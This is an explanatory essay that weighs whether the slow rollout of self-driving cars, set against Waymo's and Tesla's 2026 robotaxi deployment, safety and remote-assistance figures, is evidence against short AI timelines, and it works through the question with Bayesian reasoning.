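# Does the slow arrival of self-driving cars count against short AI timelines?

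## What is the argument from self-driving cars?

Sceptics of short AI timelines argue that if driving has taken this long to automate, a machine able to do almost any intellectual job must be a long way off. Engineers have been building cars that steer themselves since the 1980s, and during the 2010s some executives promised fully driverless cars within a few years. Those dates have passed, and as of December 2026 driverless taxis carry passengers in certain cities, but no car can drive everywhere a person can.

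Two especially clear versions of the argument are the roboticist Rodney Brooks's essay *AGI Has Been Delayed* (May 2019) and Yarrow Bouchard's *If AGI is imminent, why can’t I hail a robotaxi?* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where people often debate AI forecasts. Brooks and Bouchard reason differently, so an objection that weakens one version may not weaken the other.

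### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Forecasters have in mind something like a single system that could draft a contract one day and debug a payroll program the next, picking up each job roughly as a new employee would. They disagree about whether the definition should include physical tasks. A reader asked Brooks whether an AGI would be able to drive, since driving seems closer to reflex than to reasoning. Brooks replied that a system that can't do what humans can learn to do is less general than a human, and so is not AGI.

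Paul Christiano's *Self driving car bets* (2023) defines transformative AI as systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. Software that could replace any tax lawyer or chip designer at low cost would have that kind of impact even if it could not drive. If AGI must by definition be able to drive, it cannot arrive before AI learns to drive, but transformative AI could.

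People with short timelines think that AGI or transformative AI is likely within about ten years of their forecast. For example, in 2019 the inventor Ray Kurzweil still expected human-level machine intelligence by 2029. In 2023, Christiano gave transformative AI roughly a 30% chance of arriving by July 2033, which falls short of "likely", but he added that the AGI researchers he most respected tended to think 30% was too low.

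The usual scale for driving automation comes from the engineering body SAE. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). A Level 3 system drives, but a human must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system does all the driving and can bring the car to a safe state if something breaks, but only within set areas and conditions. The standard gives the example of a system confined to a "geo-fenced urban center", meaning a zone with a digital boundary. A Level 5 system has no such boundary. In older SAE wording, reproduced in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, it copes with all road and environmental conditions "that can be managed by a human driver". Such a car could drive from a city garage up an unfamiliar farm track in the rain, if a human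 driver could.

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver aboard, and today's robotaxis are Level 4 services. In 2019, Brooks proposed three tests for a real robotaxi: it has no safety driver, members of the public choose the destination and pay, and it runs on ordinary streets among human drivers. Companies also use remote assistance, in which staff at a distance advise or direct a car that is stuck, so a service can pass all three tests and still rely on people. Brooks (2026) recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff so many requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that a backlog built up.

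A disengagement occurs when a human takes over from the driving system, for example because the car has not slowed for a cyclist. Older forecasts rely heavily on this measure. Brooks noted in 2019 that Uber was aiming for one intervention every 13 miles and was far from reaching it. California used to require companies to report disengagements, but it dropped the requirement in rules adopted on 28 April 2026, according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules* (2026). The California DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they mixed precautionary and routine takeovers with real failures. Companies must now report when a test driver steps in after a malfunction. An old chart of falling disengagement rates is therefore weak evidence of how close driving was to being solved.

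### The premises

Put in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Driving needs less than general intelligence. Anything with general intelligence could learn to drive, while a machine could drive well and be able to do little else.
2. Capable people have put great effort into automating driving, for a long time.
3. Driving is still not solved.
4. If general intelligence were near, a problem that needs much less of it would already have fallen.
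5. So general intelligence is not near.

Few people dispute the second premise. Brooks was in the audience in 1987 when the engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that a vehicle had driven itself at 90 kilometres an hour on the autobahn outside Munich. In an April 2019 interview with The Verge, *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?*, Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project before running the start-up Aurora, said that around 100 companies were working on driverless cars. He called the task perhaps the most complicated engineering problem that anyone was then trying to solve.

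The third premise depends on the meaning of "solved", which has changed. Brooks points out in the 2026 scorecard that a "self-driving car" once meant any car that could operate with nobody driving it, on board or remotely, and that people pictured a family car. The phrase now makes people think of a taxi service. In May 2019, Brooks wrote that every trial on public roads still had a safety human on board. By January 2026, Brooks was describing Waymo and Zoox as working driverless services, with a good deal of human help. Someone who states the third premise today has to use "solved" to mean Level 5, driverless cars at large scale, or driverless cars without remote staff.

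Most of the dispute is over the first and fourth premises. The first, that driving is easier than general intelligence, sounds obvious mainly because most adults can drive and few can do research mathematics. Whether difficulty for people predicts difficulty for machines is an old question in robotics. The fourth premise is that the easier problem should be solved first, by a noticeable margin. Someone could accept the first premise and still think that self-driving cars and general intelligence will arrive within a year or two of each other.

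### Brooks and the lower bound

Brooks started from a remark by Urmson, who had once hoped that his son would never need a driving licence but by 2019 was saying that driverless cars would join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks gave this weight because Urmson was an enthusiast with more than ten years in the field and a company to promote. Brooks's central claim was that "a self driving car is certainly a lower bound on human level intelligence". When readers objected that cities could adapt their roads to suit the cars, Brooks called the point irrelevant and restated the argument in terms of sets, saying that the abilities of an AGI strictly include the ability to drive, so AGI will take at least as long as self-driving cars.

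In symbols, if T(drive) is the year in which a machine can first drive as a person can, and T(AGI) the year of the first AGI, then

T(AGI) ≥ T(drive).

Given Brooks's definition of AGI, the inequality is true, but it is weak because it allows AGI and self-driving cars to arrive at the same time. The earliest date it allows for AGI depends on when self-driving cars arrive, which Urmson's range, counted from 2019, puts between 2049 and 2069. Brooks compared those dates with AGI forecasts from the time. At a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 37% of survey respondents expected it within five to ten years, which the inequality rules out if Urmson's range is right. A survey by the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to humanity's future, pointed to about 2050, at the early end of the range.

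Brooks also called the experts in a book by the writer Martin Ford "wildly optimistic" on average, but the inequality alone does not support this. The average answer of those 18 experts was 2099, thirty years after the late end of Urmson's range. That is optimistic only if driving is a very low bound, with much more work needed after it, as Brooks believes. He asserts this in the essay without arguing for it. In the comments he was less sure of the distance, and said it was an open question whether true Level 5 driving needs full AGI. If it does, the bound still holds, but AGI would not come decades after Level 5 driving.

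Another problem is that the 30 to 50 years refer to a rollout. Urmson told The Verge that small deployments would come within five years and that the technology would then "phase in over the next 30 to 50 years". A car able to drive wherever people drive might appear early or late in that period. One of Brooks's readers made much the same complaint in 2019, citing several other quotations from Urmson, including a forecast of tens of thousands of vehicles on the road within five years. Brooks answered that the early deployments would not be Level 5 and that Urmson clearly put Level 5 itself 30 to 50 years away. The point about early deployments is fair, but Urmson gave no date for Level 5 in the interview. He spoke of Levels 4 and 5 together as the driverless vehicles that would change transport.

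### Bouchard's question

Bouchard's version starts from an observation about cars rather than a forecast. In December 2023, no company had reached Level 5, and every project still relied on a human, either in the driver's seat or on call to assist remotely. Bouchard asked how likely this would be if AGI were going to arrive by, say, 2030 or 2035. Bouchard's intuition was that it would be unlikely, because driving seemed like a relatively easy problem that AI should solve fairly early on the way from winning video games to solving nearly everything.

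Bouchard's argument is about probability, so it can be partly right. It makes an early AGI look less likely, by an amount that depends on how surprising the absence of self-driving cars is, whereas Brooks's inequality rules out any AGI that arrives before self-driving cars. Bouchard's argument also requires a comparison with how likely the same absence would be if AGI were decades away, which the post leaves implicit.

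Bouchard listed six reasons why the intuition could be wrong and rated how plausible each one was. The fifth and sixth came from a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who also writes about AI forecasts.

1. Driving may be an AGI-level problem, or much closer to one than it seems. Bouchard rated this highly plausible.
2. AI progress may be such a steep exponential that only a short time separates Level 5 from AGI. (Moderately plausible.)
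3. Training data on the scale of the internet may not exist for driving. Bouchard thought this fairly implausible, and took Tesla to be a clear counterexample.
4. Robotics in general may be too hard for an AI that is otherwise transformative or general, or may not matter to it. Bouchard found this highly implausible and called it special pleading.
5. The computer inside a car is small, which limits the size of the model it can run, whereas large language models sit in data centres with far more room and power. Bouchard called this the most plausible objection, but wondered why Tesla did not fill the boot of a car with graphics processors to see whether that helped.
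6. Self-driving cars do not get to learn by trial and error and become gradually more reliable, as language models do. Bouchard rated this somewhat plausible, with the counterargument that Tesla's Autopilot does make mistakes, which its human drivers correct.

The most substantial reply came from Steven Byrnes, who thought the twelve years left until the end of 2035 were enough for a new subfield of AI to grow from almost nothing. Twelve years earlier, neural networks had been a minor area of AI. Byrnes meant this only as an argument against confident scepticism about AGI by 2035, not as a reason to be confident that AGI would arrive by then.

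### Three different conclusions

People who cite self-driving cars often conflate three claims. The first is that AGI is far off, which concerns what machines will be able to do and when. Brooks's essay and Bouchard's post both argue for this claim, which depends on the premises about difficulty and timing.

The second claim is that general AI, once it exists, will spread slowly. Cars could support this even if they show nothing about the first claim, because a working technology still has to get permits, pay for itself and earn trust. Someone can also expect AGI by 2030 and still expect hospitals to take another twenty years to reorganise around it. Urmson's figure of 30 to 50 years fits this second claim best. In his 2026 scorecard, Brooks likewise separates the speed of research from the speeds of hype, large-scale deployment and economic change, and complains that people move between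 them as if they were the same. The 2019 essay comes close to doing this when it uses a figure for the rollout of cars as a lower bound on when AGI will arrive.

The third claim is that enthusiasts were wrong about cars, so what enthusiasts now say about AGI should be discounted. Brooks has made this case too. Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes him comparing the hubris about driverless cars in January 2018, when he made his first dated predictions, to the hubris in 2023 about ChatGPT as a step towards imminent AGI. This argument doesn't depend on how hard driving is, but it does depend on an accurate record of who predicted what, and Christiano disputes the usual version of that record. In 2016 Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023, and lost, but remembers nearly everyone consulted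 at the time, including people who worked on the cars, saying that the odds were too generous.

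## Are self-driving cars still undeployed?

Self-driving cars are deployed, but they do very little of the driving. As of December 2026, the public can hail a taxi with no one in the driver's seat in more than a dozen American cities. These taxis account for roughly one in every 10,000 miles that Americans drive, and each stays within an area set by its operator.

### From the desert to Phoenix

Three public contests run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, turned self-driving cars from a small academic subject into something like an industry. In March 2004, 15 vehicles started a course of about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert, and the best got stuck after a little over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. The third contest, in November 2007, was held on the streets of a disused air base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic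 rules and deal with other moving cars. Six finished, and Urmson was the technical director of the winning team.

Google hired several of the contestants, including Urmson, and began its own project in 2009. In October 2015, a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype that had no steering wheel. In 2016 the project became Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo began charging for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with safety drivers aboard, and opened a fully driverless service there to the public in October 2020. That service literally met the three tests for a real robotaxi that Brooks had proposed the year before.

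The Phoenix service began five years after Mahan's ride, and growth was slow for several years after that. Waymo's main American rival, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, dropped out after California suspended its driverless permits in October 2023. In May 2024, Waymo was giving only about 50,000 rides a week.

### The operators in December 2026

Waymo is now by far the largest American operator. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that its map showed 15 US cities at the end of October 2026. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gives 13 operating areas a few weeks later. The difference seems to come from how places are counted, since San José can be its own city or part of the San Francisco Bay Area.

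Waymo's fleet has also grown since the summer. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduced a city-by-city breakdown totaling at least 3,800 cars at the start of September. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles to correct how they behaved around closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

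Most of these cars are in a few places. In Herger's breakdown, San Francisco had more than 1,200, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500, while Denver, San Diego, San Antonio and Tampa had only dozens each. Some of the small services are very new. Waymo opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026).

Tesla runs a smaller service. In November 2026 it was carrying riders in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and in the Bay Area, where a driver still supervises each car (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). The Cybercab is a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals.

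Tesla's mileage is less clear. On 3 September, the company announced that its robotaxis had passed one million miles without a safety monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By late November, Waymo was driving a million miles in little more than a day. On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total included supervised driving. Tesla's two totals may therefore measure different things and should not be read as tenfold growth in three months.

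China has services of comparable size. Baidu, the search company, reported that its Apollo Go robotaxis had reached 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, a level Waymo had reached six months earlier. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis there, with smaller fleets.

Self-driving trucks are further behind. Urmson's company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in the spring of 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though Aurora said the observer would not drive.

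### Three ride counts that seem to disagree

Published figures for Waymo's rides seem to conflict. In November 2026 the company put its total at more than half a million rides a week, a figure repeated in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Yet Waymo reported 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone for September, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Herger estimated about 4 million rides a month across all cities.

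Part of the confusion comes from mixing weekly and monthly figures. California's September count is about 357,000 rides a week, which is consistent with a total of half a million a week and leaves at least 143,000 for the other states. Herger's figure of 4 million a month is the one that needs explaining, because it would be about 920,000 a week.

Herger seems to have overestimated Waymo's total rides by treating 1.4 million a month, which looks like the figure for all of California, as the figure for the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area had just under a third of the cars, so Herger scaled up from that share to the whole fleet. By Hubbard's numbers, Waymo's rides across California averaged almost exactly 1.4 million a month in the second quarter of 2026. California has about 55% of the fleet on Herger's own breakdown, which implies a total of about 2.5 million rides a month, or 590,000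 a week. Using September's record count instead gives about 650,000 a week.

Both results assume that a car in Nashville is as busy as one in San Francisco, which probably overstates the number of rides in the newer cities. Waymo was probably giving between 500,000 and 650,000 rides a week in September 2026.

### How fast the rides are growing

If a quantity grows exponentially, two dated figures are enough to work out its doubling time:

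doubling time = time elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(later figure ÷ earlier figure)

Waymo passed 250,000 rides a week in April 2025 and announced 500,000 on 26 March 2026, a doubling in about 11 months, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, by Oh, starts from 50,000 rides a week in May 2024. That is a tenfold rise in 22 months, or a doubling every 6.6 months on average. The longer period gives a faster rate because growth slowed partway through, from a fivefold increase in the first 11 months to a twofold increase in the next 11.

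Growth seems to have slowed again since March. Hubbard found that California's rides in September were up 50% on a year earlier, a doubling time of about 20 months. This probably understates national growth, because California is Waymo's most mature market and the company stopped using freeways for more than two months in the middle of 2026. But an 11-month doubling time would have put the national total at a little over 700,000 rides a week in September, above even the higher of the two estimates. At the end of 2025, Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. According to a machine-written forecast by FutureSearch, Alphabet gave no new weekly figure in its July or October earnings calls, and Waymo is very unlikely to reach a million by the end of the year.

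Annual totals are less sensitive to a good or bad month. Waymo (2026) counted 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times the 2024 total.

### What share of driving this is

Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By the end of June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million, according to the safety page where Waymo publishes its crash data. That is an increase of 144 million miles in nine months, or about 192 million a year. All vehicles in the United States drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, according to the same page. Waymo's annual rate is about 0.006% of that, or one mile in 17,000.

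The share has risen since. FutureSearch puts Waymo at about 6 million driverless miles a week in late November 2026, which would make the share 0.01%, or about one mile in 10,000. Tesla's mileage is too small to change either figure much. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests this is partly because the fleet grew faster than demand and cars were getting into position for new territory.

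Waymo looks larger when compared with ride-hailing companies. Lyft, the smaller of the two big American ones, reported 828 million rides for 2024, or about 16 million a week. Waymo's 500,000 to 650,000 weekly rides would be 3% or 4% of Lyft's total, and a much smaller fraction of Lyft's and Uber's combined.

Self-driving cars would need ten more doublings to go from one mile in 10,000 to a tenth of all driving. That would take about nine years if each doubling took 11 months, and about 17 years at California's recent pace. Extrapolating that far is risky, because the supply of cars or local permits could keep the fleet from growing exponentially. But the calculation shows that a technology can double every year and still barely register in national statistics for a long time.

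### The safety record

Waymo's analysis of those 271.3 million miles found 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark. It found 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or a death. These counts include every qualifying crash in which something struck a moving Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

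The Waymo crash data come from reports that federal rules require the company to file. For human drivers, the analysts counted police-recorded crashes of passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the same counties, then divided by the miles people drove on those roads. They gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts have more crashes. They also raised the human injury rate, because people never report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police.

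The second adjustment favours Waymo. Without it, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

Another complication is that Waymos sometimes drive empty, which should make the company's injury figures look better. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, but a robotaxi between fares has nobody, so some collisions that would injure a driver cannot injure anyone in the Waymo. Airbags give a partial check because they can deploy in an empty car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were also down by 82%.

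Independent researchers have found a smaller benefit, though with a different measure and older data. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The study covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers. Only in Austin was Waymo's crash rate higher than that of human drivers. Waymo did not open its service to the public there until 2025, so the Austin sample must have been small. In Waymo's own later data, Austin has 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

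The usual objection is that Waymo chose where to drive. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' complaint that the cars keep to urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. This only weakly undermines the comparison itself, because the benchmark covers human drivers in the same districts. Waymo says that it cannot adjust for the time of day and that there is no perfect like-for-like comparison, but only a very large mismatch would produce a gap of this size.

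The objection is much stronger against the claim that the cars could drive safely elsewhere. The five areas in the data get no appreciable snow. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo paused driverless rides nationwide in November 2026 after California had barred them. The record covers too few miles to establish much about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles, so at that rate we would expect only three or four in 271 million miles.

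### The people behind the cars

Robotaxis have no driver, but they still rely on human staff. According to a 2024 Waymo blog post, when a car meets something it cannot interpret, such as an ambiguous set of traffic cones, it sends a question to a remote worker, who looks at the camera feeds and answers. The worker can also pick a lane or propose a path, but the car's software still steers and brakes, and it can reject the suggestion. In remote driving, by contrast, a person at a distance controls the car. Other employees go out to collect cars that remote workers cannot get moving again.

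Companies have disclosed only partial staffing figures, usually under pressure. In late 2023, after *The New York Times* reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations staff for every car, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time. In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any moment for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

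Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI side of Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, thinks the empty driver's seat is a little deceptive. "We haven't actually removed the person, we've moved them", he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He also admitted that he knows nothing specific about how Waymo's system works.

California's filings can be used to test this. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars there stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, which is about four times per 100 rides, or once every 206 miles. The cars covered 33.3 million miles, which would take 2.2 million hours at an average of 15 miles an hour. If each stop took five minutes of a worker's time, which is a guess, the help would total about 13,500 hours, or 0.6% of the driving time. The criticism therefore looks wrong as a claim about labour, because a few people are doing what would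 otherwise take thousands of drivers. These figures are averages, though, and requests can all arrive at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

The criticism holds up better as a claim about what the car can do on its own. A typical American drives about 13,500 miles a year. Over that distance, a private car that needed help as often as Waymo's cars do would need it about 65 times, or more than once a week. If no one were available to help, the car might stay where it had stopped. The rate of help per mile is not obviously falling, since it was the same in the second and third quarters of 2026.

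### Which version of the premise survives

"Driving is still not solved" can mean at least three things, and the evidence treats them differently.

- **No driverless service is open to the public.** This is false, and has been since October 2020. Anyone who repeats it is working from an old picture of the industry.
- **Driverless cars do only a tiny part of all driving.** This is true, by a factor of thousands.
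- **No system can drive everywhere that a human can.** This is true as well. The service areas in Herger's breakdown, together with the 250 square miles that Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports for late October, come to about 1,850 square miles. That is 0.05% of the land area of the United States, and even there the cars need remote help.

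The argument against short timelines depends on the last of these. Brooks's inequality is about the year in which a machine can first drive as a person can, and Bouchard's question was about the lack of Level 5 and the human who is always on call, so neither is about market share. Self-driving cars' tiny share of driving is mainly relevant to the separate claim that general AI will spread slowly. Even a service area is ambiguous evidence of ability, because its edge marks where the operator has chosen to offer rides, and the car might or might not be able to drive beyond it.

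The surviving premise is also narrower than Brooks's original one. In 2019 the unsolved problem was driving without a human aboard. By December 2026 it had shrunk to snow, unmapped roads, freeway construction zones and a puzzling situation roughly every 200 miles. Sceptics can reply that these remaining problems are the part of driving that takes real understanding, and they may be right. But the more understanding these problems require, the harder it is to defend the argument's first premise, that driving needs much less than general intelligence.

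## How should a slow rollout change a probability?

No car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can drive, and Bouchard treated that as evidence against an early AGI. But a forecaster who knows only that this makes AGI "look further off" can't tell whether to cut an estimate of 30% to 28% or to 3%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows what determines the size of the cut.

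### A worked example

The rule is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% is odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. In this form, the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

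Suppose a forecaster in 2023 is considering the hypothesis that AGI will arrive by 2033, and observes that no car can yet drive wherever a person can. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The forecaster starts with a 30% probability that AGI is less than ten years away. The forecaster gives a slow rollout of self-driving cars a probability of 0.90 if AGI is more than ten years away, and 0.75 if it is less. The other 0.10 in the first case is the chance that driving turned out to be easy and general intelligence did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.90, or 0.83, so the odds fall from 0.43 to 0.36, which is a probability of 26%.

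A sceptic might agree with all of this except the 0.75, thinking that if AGI were so close, somebody would very likely have solved driving already. If the sceptic therefore gives missing cars a probability of only 0.30, the likelihood ratio is 0.33, the odds fall to 0.14, and the probability of short timelines falls to 12.5%.

Raising the 0.90 to 1 would only change the two answers to 24% and 11%. The two forecasters disagree mainly about how likely it was that self-driving cars would still be missing if AGI were less than ten years away. For the absence of self-driving cars alone to lower a forecast from 30% to 1%, that probability would have to be about 0.02, which would mean being nearly certain that self-driving cars would arrive well before AGI.

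The disputed number is a weighted average over different ways AGI could arrive by 2033. In some, driving is easy and machines master it early. In others, driving is about as hard as expert work, or progress is so fast at the end that cars and AGI arrive almost together. Most of Bouchard's six possible objections are reasons to take the second group of scenarios seriously. If missing cars had a probability of 0.20 in the first group and 0.95 in the second, the forecaster who said 0.75 must have given the second group a weight of about 73%, and the sceptic who said 0.30 must have given it about 13%.

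The absence of self-driving cars should also change those weights. Among scenarios where AGI still arrives by 2033, the sceptic's weight on "driving is not so easy" rises from 13% to 42%. Their absence therefore counts partly against an early AGI and partly against the assumption that driving is easy. Someone who was badly wrong about cars can learn from the mistake and still reasonably keep most of their confidence in an early AGI.

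In *Self driving car bets*, Christiano says that losing the bets was a reason to trust sceptical starting assumptions more, but only "a pretty small update", because an event with even odds is quite likely not to happen.

### Using one fact several times

Each piece of evidence should go into the calculation once. If the sceptic applied the same likelihood ratio of 0.33 three times, the estimate would fall from 30% to 1.6% instead of 12.5%. This can happen by accident when several parts of an argument rely on the same fact.

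Christiano raised this problem in 2023 in response to the essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, wrote it to answer a contest question from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than about $25 an hour. This is a much higher bar than Christiano's transformative AI. Even automating every driving job would not meet it on its own.

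The essay lists ten things that must happen by 2043. It estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened or are on course to happen, and multiplies the ten probabilities.

| What must happen by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
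| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use driving to support their first estimate, 60% for algorithms. They look at four tasks that AI had not mastered by 2023: walking, simulating a worm's nervous system, driving, and reading medical scans. They call self-driving "child's play" compared to AGI and describe slow progress on such tasks as a "bearish signal".

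Driving came up again when readers questioned the 40% estimate for fast learning. Christiano had argued that AI systems could learn quickly by running thousands of copies in parallel. In the forum discussion, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Sanders replied that this works for a game such as Go because a computer can simulate the board with little computation and score the result. Driving has neither advantage, so companies have to send fleets out over millions of real miles and need people to supervise the cars and label the data. Sanders gave this as part of the reason companies can't teach a car to drive overnight by adding processors.

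Christiano answered that the essay already had two other explanations for slow progress in driving, inadequate algorithms and too little computing power. He asked, "Doesn't each of those factors on its own explain the difficulty of self-driving?" If so, it was unclear how the slow progress could also be evidence for a third obstacle.

The objection is correct as a point about Bayes' rule. The 40% is the chance of fast learning *given that the right algorithms exist*, and according to the essay, the cars of 2023 did not have those algorithms. They would have learned slowly whether or not learning speed was a separate obstacle, so the likelihood ratio for that obstacle is close to 1, and their slowness is little evidence of how fast a system with better algorithms would learn.

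Sanders fairly argued that driving illustrates how expensive feedback can slow learning. One good example is enough to show that fast learning is not certain, as Sanders said. But the example gives little reason to choose 40% over 90%, and Sanders was open to a higher number. Raising that estimate to 90% would increase the final answer from 0.4% to 0.9%, so the repeated use of driving is not the main reason the answer is so low.

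The multiplication matters more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they defend theirs by saying that each estimate assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Another commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* doubted that the estimates had risen enough to reflect this, because the first five steps looked like parts of a single trend. An algorithm good enough for AGI would probably also learn quickly, run cheaply and control robots well. If so, most of the first five estimates should be close to 100% once the first step has succeeded.

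### When general AI can be measured directly

Driving is an indirect sign of how close AGI is, because it matters to forecasts mainly for what it suggests about AI in general. An indirect sign is most useful when there is no direct measure. For example, someone without a thermometer can judge the temperature outside by how many people are wearing coats, but the coats add very little once there is a thermometer.

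In 2016, when Christiano began betting on cars, there were no general-purpose AI systems worth testing, so progress in driving was one of the better clues about AI timelines. As of December 2026, anyone can give a general AI system a programming job or a set of accounts and check the work.

Both likelihoods in Bayes' rule should take account of everything the forecaster already knows, including the results of direct tests. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a slow rollout is under each hypothesis, given those results. Suppose the sceptic has already studied the tests and adjusted the 30% accordingly. The estimate now includes much of what driving could have added, so the remaining likelihood ratio might be 0.9 instead of 0.33. If the adjusted estimate were still 30%, the slow rollout would lower it only to 28%.

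The 2023 essay contains an example of this overlap. Alongside driving, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe a charity's chatbot for people with eating disorders. The charity shut it down within days because it was giving advice that could make anorexia worse, which the charity said it had not seen in thousands of test conversations. This failure is direct evidence that language models of the time were unreliable, so a reader who already knows about it learns less from hearing that AI drivers are unreliable too. One of Bouchard's readers similarly said that anyone familiar with generative AI should already know how unreliable it is, without considering cars.

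Evidence from driving can still help a forecaster interpret the direct tests of general AI systems. In *Self driving car bets*, Christiano says that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than performance on academic benchmarks would suggest. Companies have spent years and a lot of money trying to close such a gap for cars. Their experience is a reason to expect a delay between general AI systems doing well on tests and doing equally well in ordinary use, though the delay need not be as long as it was for cars.

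The same reasoning limits how much good news about cars should matter. A forecaster with good direct measurements of general AI should not become much more confident that AGI will arrive early because Waymo has opened in another city.

### Evidence has to be able to count both ways

If missing driverless cars are evidence against an early AGI, then their arrival would have been evidence for it. Bayes' rule also fixes how the two possible updates must balance:

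prior = P(cars missing) × estimate if missing + P(cars present) × estimate if present

The sceptic in the worked example started with an estimate of 30%. Before knowing the outcome, the sceptic would have put the overall chance of there being no general driverless cars in 2023 at 72%, and the chance of there being some at 28%. Their absence lowers the estimate to 12.5%. Their presence would have had to raise it to 75%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by those chances, must average 30%. The other forecaster's estimate fell only to 26%, and the presence of the cars would have had to raise it to 52%.

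This gives a test for anyone who cites the slow arrival of self-driving cars as evidence against short AI timelines. Someone who would barely have changed their timelines if Level 5 cars had arrived in 2023, perhaps saying that driving is a narrow skill with little connection to general intelligence, has no grounds for a large update from their absence.

The test also applies to the financial evidence in the 2023 essay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated falling investment as a bad sign for self-driving, and noted that Waymo had raised outside money at a valuation of "only $30B". Waymo's backers have since valued it at $126 billion, according to Hong. Anyone who lowered their estimate because of the earlier valuation should raise it now that the company is valued at over four times as much.

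Some sceptics seem unaware of recent progress in self-driving. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …*, lists self-driving among its reasons for doubt and says deployment is at roughly the same level as five or ten years earlier. The post is right that the cars are nowhere near replacing human drivers on a large scale, but ten years earlier the public could not hail a driverless taxi anywhere.

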